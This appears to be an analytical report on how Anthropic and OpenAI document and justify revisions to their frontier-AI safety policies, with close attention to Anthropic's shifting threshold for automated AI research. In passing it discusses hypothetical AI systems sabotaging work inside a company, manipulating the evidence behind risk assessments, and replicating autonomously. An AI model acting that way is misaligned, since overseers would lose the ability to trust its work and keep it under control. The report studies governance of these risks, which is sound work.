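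All of Zhu's second coders were language models, and the two in the 0.59 and 0.60 comparison agreed with each other more than with Zhu. A person would be a more independent second coder. Nobody has tested the present scheme in this way, so its lowest and highest counts depend on one coder's view of which readings are reasonable.

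## Anthropic's appended change log

The change log at the end of version 3.4 of the RSP has nine dated entries. The entries for the first version and the February 2026 rewrite list no individual changes. In the other seven, Anthropic lists its changes as 28 items in total. It does not cite a specific evaluation result, incident, expert or paper to support any of them.

Some items bundle several changes, and splitting them gives 36 stated changes, not counting the unspecified "minor terminology changes" in version 3.3.

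| Version | Item in the log | Stated changes | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, no longer also a class of model | 1 | Convenience | None |
| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | 1 | Threat model | None |
| 2.0 | New AI research threshold | 1 | Threat model | None |
| 2.0 | A reasoned case replaces tests fixed in advance | 1 | Convenience | Unnamed |
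| 2.0 | Evaluation interval extended from three months to six | 1 | Experience | Unnamed |
| 2.0 | General requirements replace set figures for testing | 2 | Experience | Unnamed |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 safeguards defined by outcome | 1 | Convenience | None |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 attackers specified; two ASL-2 protections dropped | 3 | Clarity (1), threat model (2) | None |
| 2.0 | Different safeguards for trusted users | 1 | Clarity | None |
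| 2.0 | New Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | 2 | Convenience | None |
| 2.0 | Governance changes | 4 | None given | None |
| 2.1 | New threshold for state weapons programmes; AI research thresholds separated | 2 | Clarity | None |
| 2.1 | Thresholds reviewed at each safeguards upgrade; promise about future tests dropped | 2 | Convenience | None |
| 2.2 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | 1 | Threat model | None |
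| 3.1 | AI research threshold redefined | 1 | Clarity | Unnamed |
| 3.1 | Use of internal feedback on Risk Reports | 1 | Clarity | None |
| 3.1 | Freedom to pause stated | 1 | Clarity | Unnamed |
| 3.2 | Trust may request an outside review | 1 | None given | None |
| 3.2 | Trust approves the reviewers | 1 | None given | None |
| 3.2 | Regular briefings for the Trust | 1 | None given | None |
| 3.3 | Novel weapons threshold revised | 1 | Clarity | None |
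| 3.3 | Rules for updates between Risk Reports | 1 | None given | None |
| 3.3 | Minor terminology changes | 0 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold revised again | 1 | Clarity | Unnamed |
| 3.4 | Fewer staff see fully unredacted Risk Reports | 1 | Threat model | None |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | 1 | Convenience | None |
| 3.4 | Redactions must be disclosed | 1 | None given | None |
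| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may share a report | 1 | Clarity | None |

Anthropic cited clarity for ten changes, more than any other reason. It cited convenience for eight, a threat model for six and experience for three, and it gave no reason for nine. It never cited a legal requirement.

Anthropic cites evidence without naming it for seven changes and gives no evidence for 29. Only the longer evaluation interval might be supported by evidence that readers can check, and only on a generous reading.

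Some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic introduced Capability and Safeguards Reports to give decision makers "a more complete picture" of the risk, and it redefined "ASL" to apply safeguards in a more targeted way. No category fits these hoped-for benefits well. Convenience is the closest, but a coder could instead record no reason for these three changes, which would give twelve changes without a reason and five for convenience.

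Anthropic sometimes cites events when it explains a change of mind. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how it tested those models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has not cited events in its change log as the reason for a change to its rules.

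### Clarifications that changed the rules

Two headings in the version 2.0 entry begin with "Clarified". Under one of them, Anthropic specified which attackers ASL-3 security has to stop, then mentioned that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against "scaled attacks" and distillation (training a second model on the first one's answers to copy its abilities). Dropping two protections is more than a clarification, and a reader who skimmed the headings would miss it.

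Anthropic's reason was that models under ASL-2 safeguards had not yet reached a harmful capability threshold. This is the closest Anthropic comes in the log to citing an evaluation result, but the claim is almost true by definition, because Anthropic's rules require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 for a model that reaches such a threshold. Stating how far below the threshold the models were would have been more informative.

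Under the other heading, Anthropic allowed ASL-3 safeguards to vary with the setting. A model open to the public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat its protections. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The distinction is sensible because people who test a model for dangerous knowledge may need it to answer questions that it should refuse to answer for the public. Anthropic did not give this reason in the log, though it mentioned safety testing and a "need for flexibility" when describing planned safeguards on its web page.

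Version 2.1 has a similar problem under the heading "Iterative Commitment". Anthropic had promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. In March 2025 it replaced that promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that the old promise added "unnecessary complexity" because thresholds don't fall naturally into levels.

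That is a reasonable argument, but the old promise also made Anthropic prepare its next tests early, a benefit the company didn't discuss. Readers of the log at least learn that the promise is gone, but on its web page Anthropic announced the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced.

The last item in version 3.4 "clarifies" that different outside reviewers can assess different parts of an unredacted Risk Report, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This lets Anthropic assign reviewers the parts that match their expertise. But no single reviewer has to see the whole report, which could matter if a weakness in one part affects the conclusions of another.

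### Arguments about threats

Anthropic made its fullest argument for the only change in version 2.2, which narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Besides its argument about universal jailbreaks, Anthropic argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they don't significantly affect the risk. It also argued that the threats from automated AI research generally involve an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

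This reasoning is open to challenge. An insider who stole a model could post it online, for example, giving large numbers of people an unguarded copy. The jailbreak argument depends on how likely theft is compared with a jailbreak, and the staff argument depends on how many employees could carry out a theft. Anthropic did not give a figure for either, although it must have had some idea of how many employees had access. On its web page, it called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

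The number of employees came up again in July 2026, when Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now promises to share the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to restrict internally, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

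This security reason is plausible, since each additional reader could leak the report. But Anthropic also relies on these readers as a check on what it withholds from the public. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers a sufficiently capable model and the public version omits too much, and the RSP notes that employees with the full text can object if they think too much was omitted. Anthropic did not discuss in the log how having fewer readers would affect that check. The minimum of 200 is also fixed, so it could become a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

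If Anthropic's growth is a reason to restrict reports, it may also be a reason to revisit the 2025 argument that few employees could steal a model. The log has no later entry on insiders, so readers can't tell from it whether this is still true. Anthropic may have tightened its security in other ways.

Anthropic was more candid about the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The first RSP required stronger safeguards for a model that reached this threshold. Since version 2.0, the RSP has required only further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. It didn't say what it had learned since then.

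### Rules that Anthropic had missed

Anthropic cites its own experience most often in the October 2024 entry. Its web page for the same date has a section called "Learning from Experience", in which Anthropic disclosed four cases where it had not met "the full letter" of the first RSP.

| Subject of the rule | What happened | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest ones finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
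| Specified tasks for testing autonomy | Anthropic used updated tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required | Resolved the ambiguity in the new text |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| A sixfold safety margin below each threshold | Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin | Noted in the new policy that it could not make such predictions confidently |

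In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. It described a change in how it tests models only for the third case.

The log has explanations for the first and last changes but no mention of the missed requirements. For example, Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with "informal estimates" of how further training and research would affect a model's abilities, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a margin should be. That may well be true, and a rule that nobody knows how to meet is a poor safeguard. But a reader who knows that Anthropic had failed to apply the rule in one domain has reason to examine the explanation more closely.

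On the web page, Anthropic also wrote that the three-day delay gave its teams time to refine their methods, "resulting in higher-quality evaluations". Even if a few extra days helped, that is weak support for adding three months to the interval. Anthropic's broader point about frequent deadlines could still justify the change.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company should track its compliance better. Several other changes in the 2024 entry also increase flexibility. For example, Anthropic stopped listing specific ASL-3 safeguards and instead defined the results that safeguards had to achieve.

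Anthropic also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It wrote that fixed tests might miss new risks, and that its best tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. The change removed a board check on how the company tests its models, and Anthropic presented that mainly as a practical matter.

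### The post behind version 3.0

In the 2024 entry, Anthropic described version 2.0 as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 ended that commitment, but no later entry records its removal. There is a hint in the version 3.1 entry, where Anthropic notes that it "may consider pausing" in more cases than the policy requires. Someone who read only the log could still believe the commitment stands.

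In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic explains the rewrite by comparing its hopes for the first RSP with what happened. It had hoped that the policy would force it to build stronger safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and it considers both hopes largely fulfilled. It had also expected that a model reaching a threshold would help to persuade companies and governments of the danger, and that governments would then help with protections too difficult for one company. Those hopes mostly failed, for three reasons:

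- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the US federal level.
- **Requirements that one company could not meet alone.** The strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

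Anthropic supports the first of these with its experience of testing for biological risks. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The log lacks this sort of evidence. However, the post gives no figures from the trial, so readers can't check Anthropic's view that the results were ambiguous.

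To support its third reason, Anthropic quotes a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND describes SL5, a security level meant to stop the most capable cyber attackers in their highest-priority operations, as "currently not possible". Readers can check the quotation, but it isn't evidence about SL4, a lower level intended to protect against theft by states. According to GovAI, SL4 was the main security requirement that Anthropic moved out of its own commitments. Anthropic quoted the report to illustrate how hard the highest levels would be to achieve, but a reader could easily take it as proof that SL4 was unachievable too.

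In the post, Anthropic names three key elements of the new policy: the separation of company plans from industry recommendations, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports. It cites the RAND report to support the separation. It bases the roadmap on its claim that the old RSP had driven it to build safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. It says Risk Reports extend a Safeguards Report from the same month, which it had found useful. Readers can confirm that the safeguards and the Safeguards Report exist, but not that they had the effects Anthropic describes. A strict coder would therefore find checkable evidence only for the separation, while a generous one would find it for all three elements.

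Even on the strict reading, this entry has one more change with checkable evidence than the other seven entries combined. This revision has the best evidence outside the log, although the log explains it less than any other.

GovAI describes six main changes in version 3.0. Only one, the separation of company plans from industry recommendations, matches an element that Anthropic lists. The other five are the end of the pause commitment, the removal of numbered safeguard levels for future models, weaker commitments on future security, a new AI research threshold and revised risk categories.

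The reasons for these changes are scattered. Anthropic explains the missing levels in an appendix to the policy, where it calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Its argument about competitors covers the changes to the pause commitment and future security, but doesn't explain why radiological and nuclear risks were removed. GovAI guessed that Anthropic now considers those risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

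Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, published a longer account of the reasoning behind it. GovAI quotes him calling the move away from an implied commitment to pause the "biggest change" in the new policy. Anthropic never uses the word "pause" in its own post. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

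GovAI reports another justification that Anthropic left out of the post. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to find this. This may be the strongest reason for the rewrite, because a policy defeats its own purpose if it discourages a company from admitting danger. It is also a reason for outsiders to check the judgements Anthropic made under the old policy. GovAI does not cite a case in which the incentive changed a result.

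GovAI's reaction was "rather negative" at first but became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the commitment and pause if necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use an exception to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. GovAI preferred the last option and valued the new reports and the Roadmap. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

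The exception is another reason GovAI was less troubled than some critics. The first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment to pause was therefore already much easier to escape before Anthropic dropped it. The log entry for version 2.0 doesn't mention the wider exception.

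GovAI still worried that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding similar reports. It was also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI argued that if the main problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

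### Two accounts of version 3.1

Anthropic explained version 3.1 on its web page as a response to readers who had "noted two areas" where the new policy could be clearer. These were the AI research threshold and whether Anthropic could still pause development when the RSP did not require it to. The company wrote that it had always been free to pause and was now stating this more clearly.

Anthropic lists three changes in the log and doesn't mention the readers. The additional change concerns how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Under the current text, staff look for gaps and weak methods in a draft report. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, and Anthropic may also use them to improve it. Anthropic doesn't say in the log which part of this was new, so anyone looking for the edit has to find it in the redline.

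Readers need both the log and the web page, because the log records the changes more completely and the page explains the reasons for them better. Someone who read only the page would miss one change entirely, as well as Anthropic's acknowledgment in the log that the new AI research threshold involved some substantive changes.

The credit to readers counts as unnamed evidence because Anthropic didn't identify them or link to their comments. GovAI had discussed both the threshold and the end of the pause commitment by 17 March 2026, about two weeks before the revision. It may have been one of the readers, but only the timing suggests this. A link would have let others judge whether Anthropic had answered the criticism or a milder version of it. For instance, a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause doesn't address GovAI's main concern, which was that Anthropic no longer promised to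 do so.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report adds

A later document can show what a change did in practice, even when the company explained little at the time. The first Risk Report after version 3.4 appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap is 30 days, the longest the new rule allows.

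Anthropic had said that the rule would make it easier to produce a thorough report. The resulting report was long, and thezvi (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered almost all of the material meaningfully new. That fits Anthropic's explanation, though we can't know how thorough the report would have been under the old rule. The commentary also describes a month's delay as a drawback, because it would have seemed fine a year earlier, but AI was now developing so fast that it seemed "like quite a while".

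The rule for updates between Risk Reports could limit that drawback. Anthropic wrote in the log for version 3.3 only that it "refines" its approach. Under the current text, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the current text sets no deadline for making it once the model is in use.

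The Long-Term Benefit Trust had been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April, but it did not do so for this one. thezvi recommended that it request one next time. Anthropic never explained why it gave the Trust this power, and the Trust hasn't used it, so there is no example of the kind of problem the power might address.

The August report also discloses an incident that could support a future change. According to The Next Web, the report's most serious disclosure was that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months while its biological weapons filters were off. Anthropic has allowed different safeguards for trusted users since 2024, and it could cite this public incident if it tightens those rules.

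Commentary on the report is also relevant to the novel weapons threshold, which Anthropic revised in May. Under the current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The scarce experts might number only in the hundreds, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

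These details make the threshold easier to apply, but thezvi argues they also narrow it. A model now counts only if it substitutes for scarce expertise, so one that made such weapons easier to develop in another way might not count. Anthropic may be right that a lack of experts is the main barrier today, but it could strengthen its case by citing the specialists or studies that led it to that view.

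Thezvi also expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Thezvi accepts that a company should sometimes loosen its rules if it has good evidence, but argues that the standard should be much higher when a decision about a model is pending.

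## How Anthropic explained its changing threshold for automated AI research

Thezvi suspects that a developer whose model crossed a threshold would change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test of this. The company added it in October 2024, revised it four times by July 2026, and disclosed in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic worries about this ability because a model that speeds up AI research could hasten every other danger the policy covers.

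### One threshold becomes two

In the log appended to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes the original threshold as one for AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development". The company reasoned that such systems could cause rapid advances that outpace its ability to assess new risks, and that they might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

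Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) separated two abilities that the company had previously grouped together. The lower level, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could "fully automate the work" of a junior, fully remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached this level, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals.

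The upper level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines the gains from more computing power with the gains from better methods. To reach this level, a model would have to speed up progress at the company or across the whole field. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to prevent theft by people working for a state.

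Anthropic also set a simpler test for ruling out both levels, which was to show that a model couldn't yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model could handle them, the company had to start testing for the thresholds themselves.

Anthropic recorded that it split the threshold to clarify which thresholds needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. In the body of the policy, it wrote that it had used commissioned research, expert forecasters and discussions with specialists to choose which capabilities to prioritise, but it did not identify the research, forecasters or specialists there.

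### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its web page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, AI R&D-4, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It said that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

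Two weeks later Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4. The only AI research threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied when Anthropic determined that a model could fit "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. Anthropic called this a "working operationalization" and wrote that it might later be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer had to show that its model couldn't replace a junior researcher, which it had struggled to do. Part of the old requirement survived in a separate threshold for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic promised to report on that risk. The log entry for the rewrite doesn't mention the old threshold, AI R&D-4, or connect its removal to Anthropic's statement of 10 February. If Anthropic dropped the threshold because it could no longer measure it reliably,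 that's a defensible reason, and the statement would have been evidence for it.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

In version 3.0, Anthropic's wording about fitting two years of progress into one could plausibly mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. On its web page, Anthropic described both readings and said it had meant the first. In the change log, it cited only "further discussion" and a wish to "better reflect our underlying intent".

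A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means getting that 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain, because the gains multiply.

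Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and her reasoning fits Anthropic's example neatly:

1. If computing power still grows 3-fold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.
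2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour.
3. Tripling the speed therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's own estimate is 4 to 9 times at the start. She thinks it may be closer to 10 after several months of fast progress, because the easier discoveries are made first. The second step's assumption is a simplification, and a different balance between labour and experiments would change the answer a lot.

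If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the same assumptions imply that research on methods goes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Methods become about 4.7 times as efficient over the year instead of 3, and effective scale grows about 14-fold. That is roughly 1.2 times the normal rate of progress. The company has then crossed the threshold on the productivity reading of version 3.0 but is far below it on the other reading.

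The productivity reading was also much easier to meet in practice. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment that heavy users in an Anthropic survey estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times. This explains why Anthropic needed to say which doubling it meant, though it doesn't prove that productivity had doubled, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as someone objects in the same thread.

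### The other edits in version 3.1

Anthropic rewrote more of the threshold in April 2026 than the ambiguous phrase. Comparing the texts of 3.0 and 3.1 turns up four further changes:

- **A second way to cross it.** The threshold is also met if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- **A different baseline.** The comparison is with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, where it used to be with 2018–2024.
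- **A test of the cause.** It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".
- **Forecasts.** The threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling.

Version 3.1 added the words "observe or expect" to the threshold. They are absent from version 3.0, which required Anthropic to determine what "a model could" do, and from the summary of thresholds in version 2.1. Anyone who opened the redline for 3.1 could see the addition, but Anthropic mentioned it neither in the log nor on its web page. Seven months later, whether Anthropic had met the threshold depended on those words.

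Anthropic could have given a good reason for the change. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited to observe a doubling would respond late. The edit makes the policy more cautious, and a sentence about it in the log would have earned the company some credit.

### Steady progress with AI's help

The July 2026 entry is more informative. In it, Anthropic addressed a question raised in discussion about whether it would have crossed the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, but would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said no, because whatever was holding progress back might keep cancelling out the help from AI. It added that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that this had "proven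 difficult to operationalize".

To exclude the steady case, Anthropic now requires progress to be double two different rates. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, as before. The other is the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. If r is the current rate, the numerical part of the test changed as follows:

Version 3.1: r ≥ 2 × (expected rate without AI)

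Version 3.4: r ≥ 2 × (expected rate without AI or fastest past rate, whichever is higher)

In a hypothetical case, progress has long run at 9-fold a year. Then computing power becomes scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that without AI the yearly gain would fall to 3-fold, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. That is two years of 3-fold progress in one year (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which meets the numerical test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the yearly gain would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9).

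The table compares this case with two others. It assumes that 9-fold was both the average rate for 2018–2024 and the fastest past rate. For the last row, it also assumes that automation is the cause and that further acceleration is likely.

| Situation | 3.0, as productivity | 3.0, as progress | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers twice as productive; 14-fold gain, against 9-fold without AI | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
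| 9-fold gain, against 3-fold without AI | Crossed | Not crossed | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |
| 81-fold gain, against 9-fold without AI | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The middle row is only arguable under version 3.1 because that version requires that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic also changed this requirement, but didn't mention it in the log. Under version 3.4, further acceleration has to seem "likely", which is a harder condition to meet.

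Anthropic's answer about steady progress makes sense if the danger is runaway progress, but it is less convincing for the other dangers of automated research. AI might be doing most of the company's research even if progress were steady. Anthropic warns in the policy that AI systems at this threshold might produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence, which could be just as true under steady progress. The separate threshold for misaligned models covers some of this risk, but its recommendations are less demanding.

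### Whether the threshold became easier or harder to meet

| Revision | Easier to meet | Harder to meet | What Anthropic recorded in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | | | The split into two levels |
| 3.0 | | No lower level | Nothing about this threshold |
| 3.1 | Forecasts count; replacing all research staff also counts | Productivity reading excluded; automation must be a plausible cause | "Some substantive changes", not specified |
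| 3.4 | | Must double the fastest past rate; further acceleration must be likely | The case of steady progress |

Overall, the threshold became harder to meet. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed AI R&D-4, which required a model to do one junior researcher's job, far less than doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.1 made the threshold easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. In version 3.4, Anthropic kept every existing condition and added to them or made them stricter, so the threshold can't have become easier to meet.

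### What outsiders could learn about the evidence

Anthropic's phrase "issues that have come up in discussion" could refer to many different conversations. At least one critical review was already public. In May 2026, between versions 3.1 and 3.4, METR (2026) published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic didn't say whether the discussion it referred to included this review.

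Section 1.3.1 of the August 2026 Risk Report covers the July revision in about a page. The report also gives Anthropic's estimate of how close it was to the threshold, which matters more for judging the revision. In the public version, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

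METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

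When Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July, the company was probably close enough to a doubling for the exact definition to matter, but a reader of the log would have thought the question about steady progress was hypothetical.

METR published its larger study in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

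The result depends on the method and on which models are included. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. Including unreleased models raised it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the earlier estimate at about 1.7 without the newest of them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

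Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The central figures alone don't quite support that conclusion. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2. The fastest past rate is also open to dispute. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and a company could try to include that faster period in its baseline if it lasted long enough.

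Outsiders can't settle this because much of the most useful evidence is secret. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. That's a serious reason, especially for a threshold about acceleration, but with such redactions even a very good change record might not have included the best evidence.

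### The November determination

In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the amended filing of 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

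Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They are compatible only because of the phrase "observe or expect". But in the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it had to leave out.

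Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in July and still declared in November that it had met it, which counts somewhat against thezvi's suspicion. The declaration also carried fewer obligations than it would have under the old policy, which required at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5. In version 3.4 the corresponding security level is only a recommendation for the industry. That fits the argument GovAI reported for the rewrite, that a company will admit danger more readily if doing so doesn't force a pause.

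The determination's requirements are unclear. Outside review is mandatory only for reports on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it may have no such model yet. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

A reader of the change log alone would have been badly prepared for this news. The log shows that Anthropic repeatedly had trouble defining the threshold and that steady progress didn't count. The reader would probably have thought that the two levels from 2025 still existed, since no later entry mentions removing the lower one. The log also doesn't mention that Anthropic could treat the threshold as met based on a forecast.

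## OpenAI's announcement summaries

OpenAI has revised the Preparedness Framework only once, on 15 April 2025. It explained the revision mainly in a twelve-item appendix to the new framework, titled "Change log", and in an announcement post with six bullet points. The framework also has an introductory section on why OpenAI updated it and a box about the risks OpenAI reclassified. Across these four texts, OpenAI states 19 changes. It doesn't name an evaluation result, an incident or a study in support of any of them, although it credits other companies' frameworks with some influence on three.

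### The post and the appendix

Each of the six bullets in OpenAI's post has a counterpart in the appendix, but the post omits some of the appendix's disclosures. OpenAI mentioned only in the appendix that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which its Preparedness team was to manage under the December 2023 beta. It also called its earlier method of checking safeguards "flawed" only in the appendix. The post covers what OpenAI added but very little of what it stopped doing.

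Readers of the post who didn't know the beta could also easily mistake a demotion of nuclear risk for extra attention to it. Under the beta, nuclear and radiological threats belonged to one of four tracked categories, which covered risks that OpenAI measured in its models and that could block a release. In the appendix, OpenAI wrote plainly that it was moving these threats to the Research Categories, a new lower tier for risks it was still studying. In the post, it introduced the new tier and listed nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "current focus areas".

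People may have been misled about autonomous replication in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the update for putting more emphasis on emerging threats such as this one. But according to AGORA's copy of the 2023 beta, a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild already counted as Critical. The new version gave the ability its own entry, but in the lower tier, where it has no threshold and doesn't require safeguards by itself until OpenAI moves it to the tracked list.

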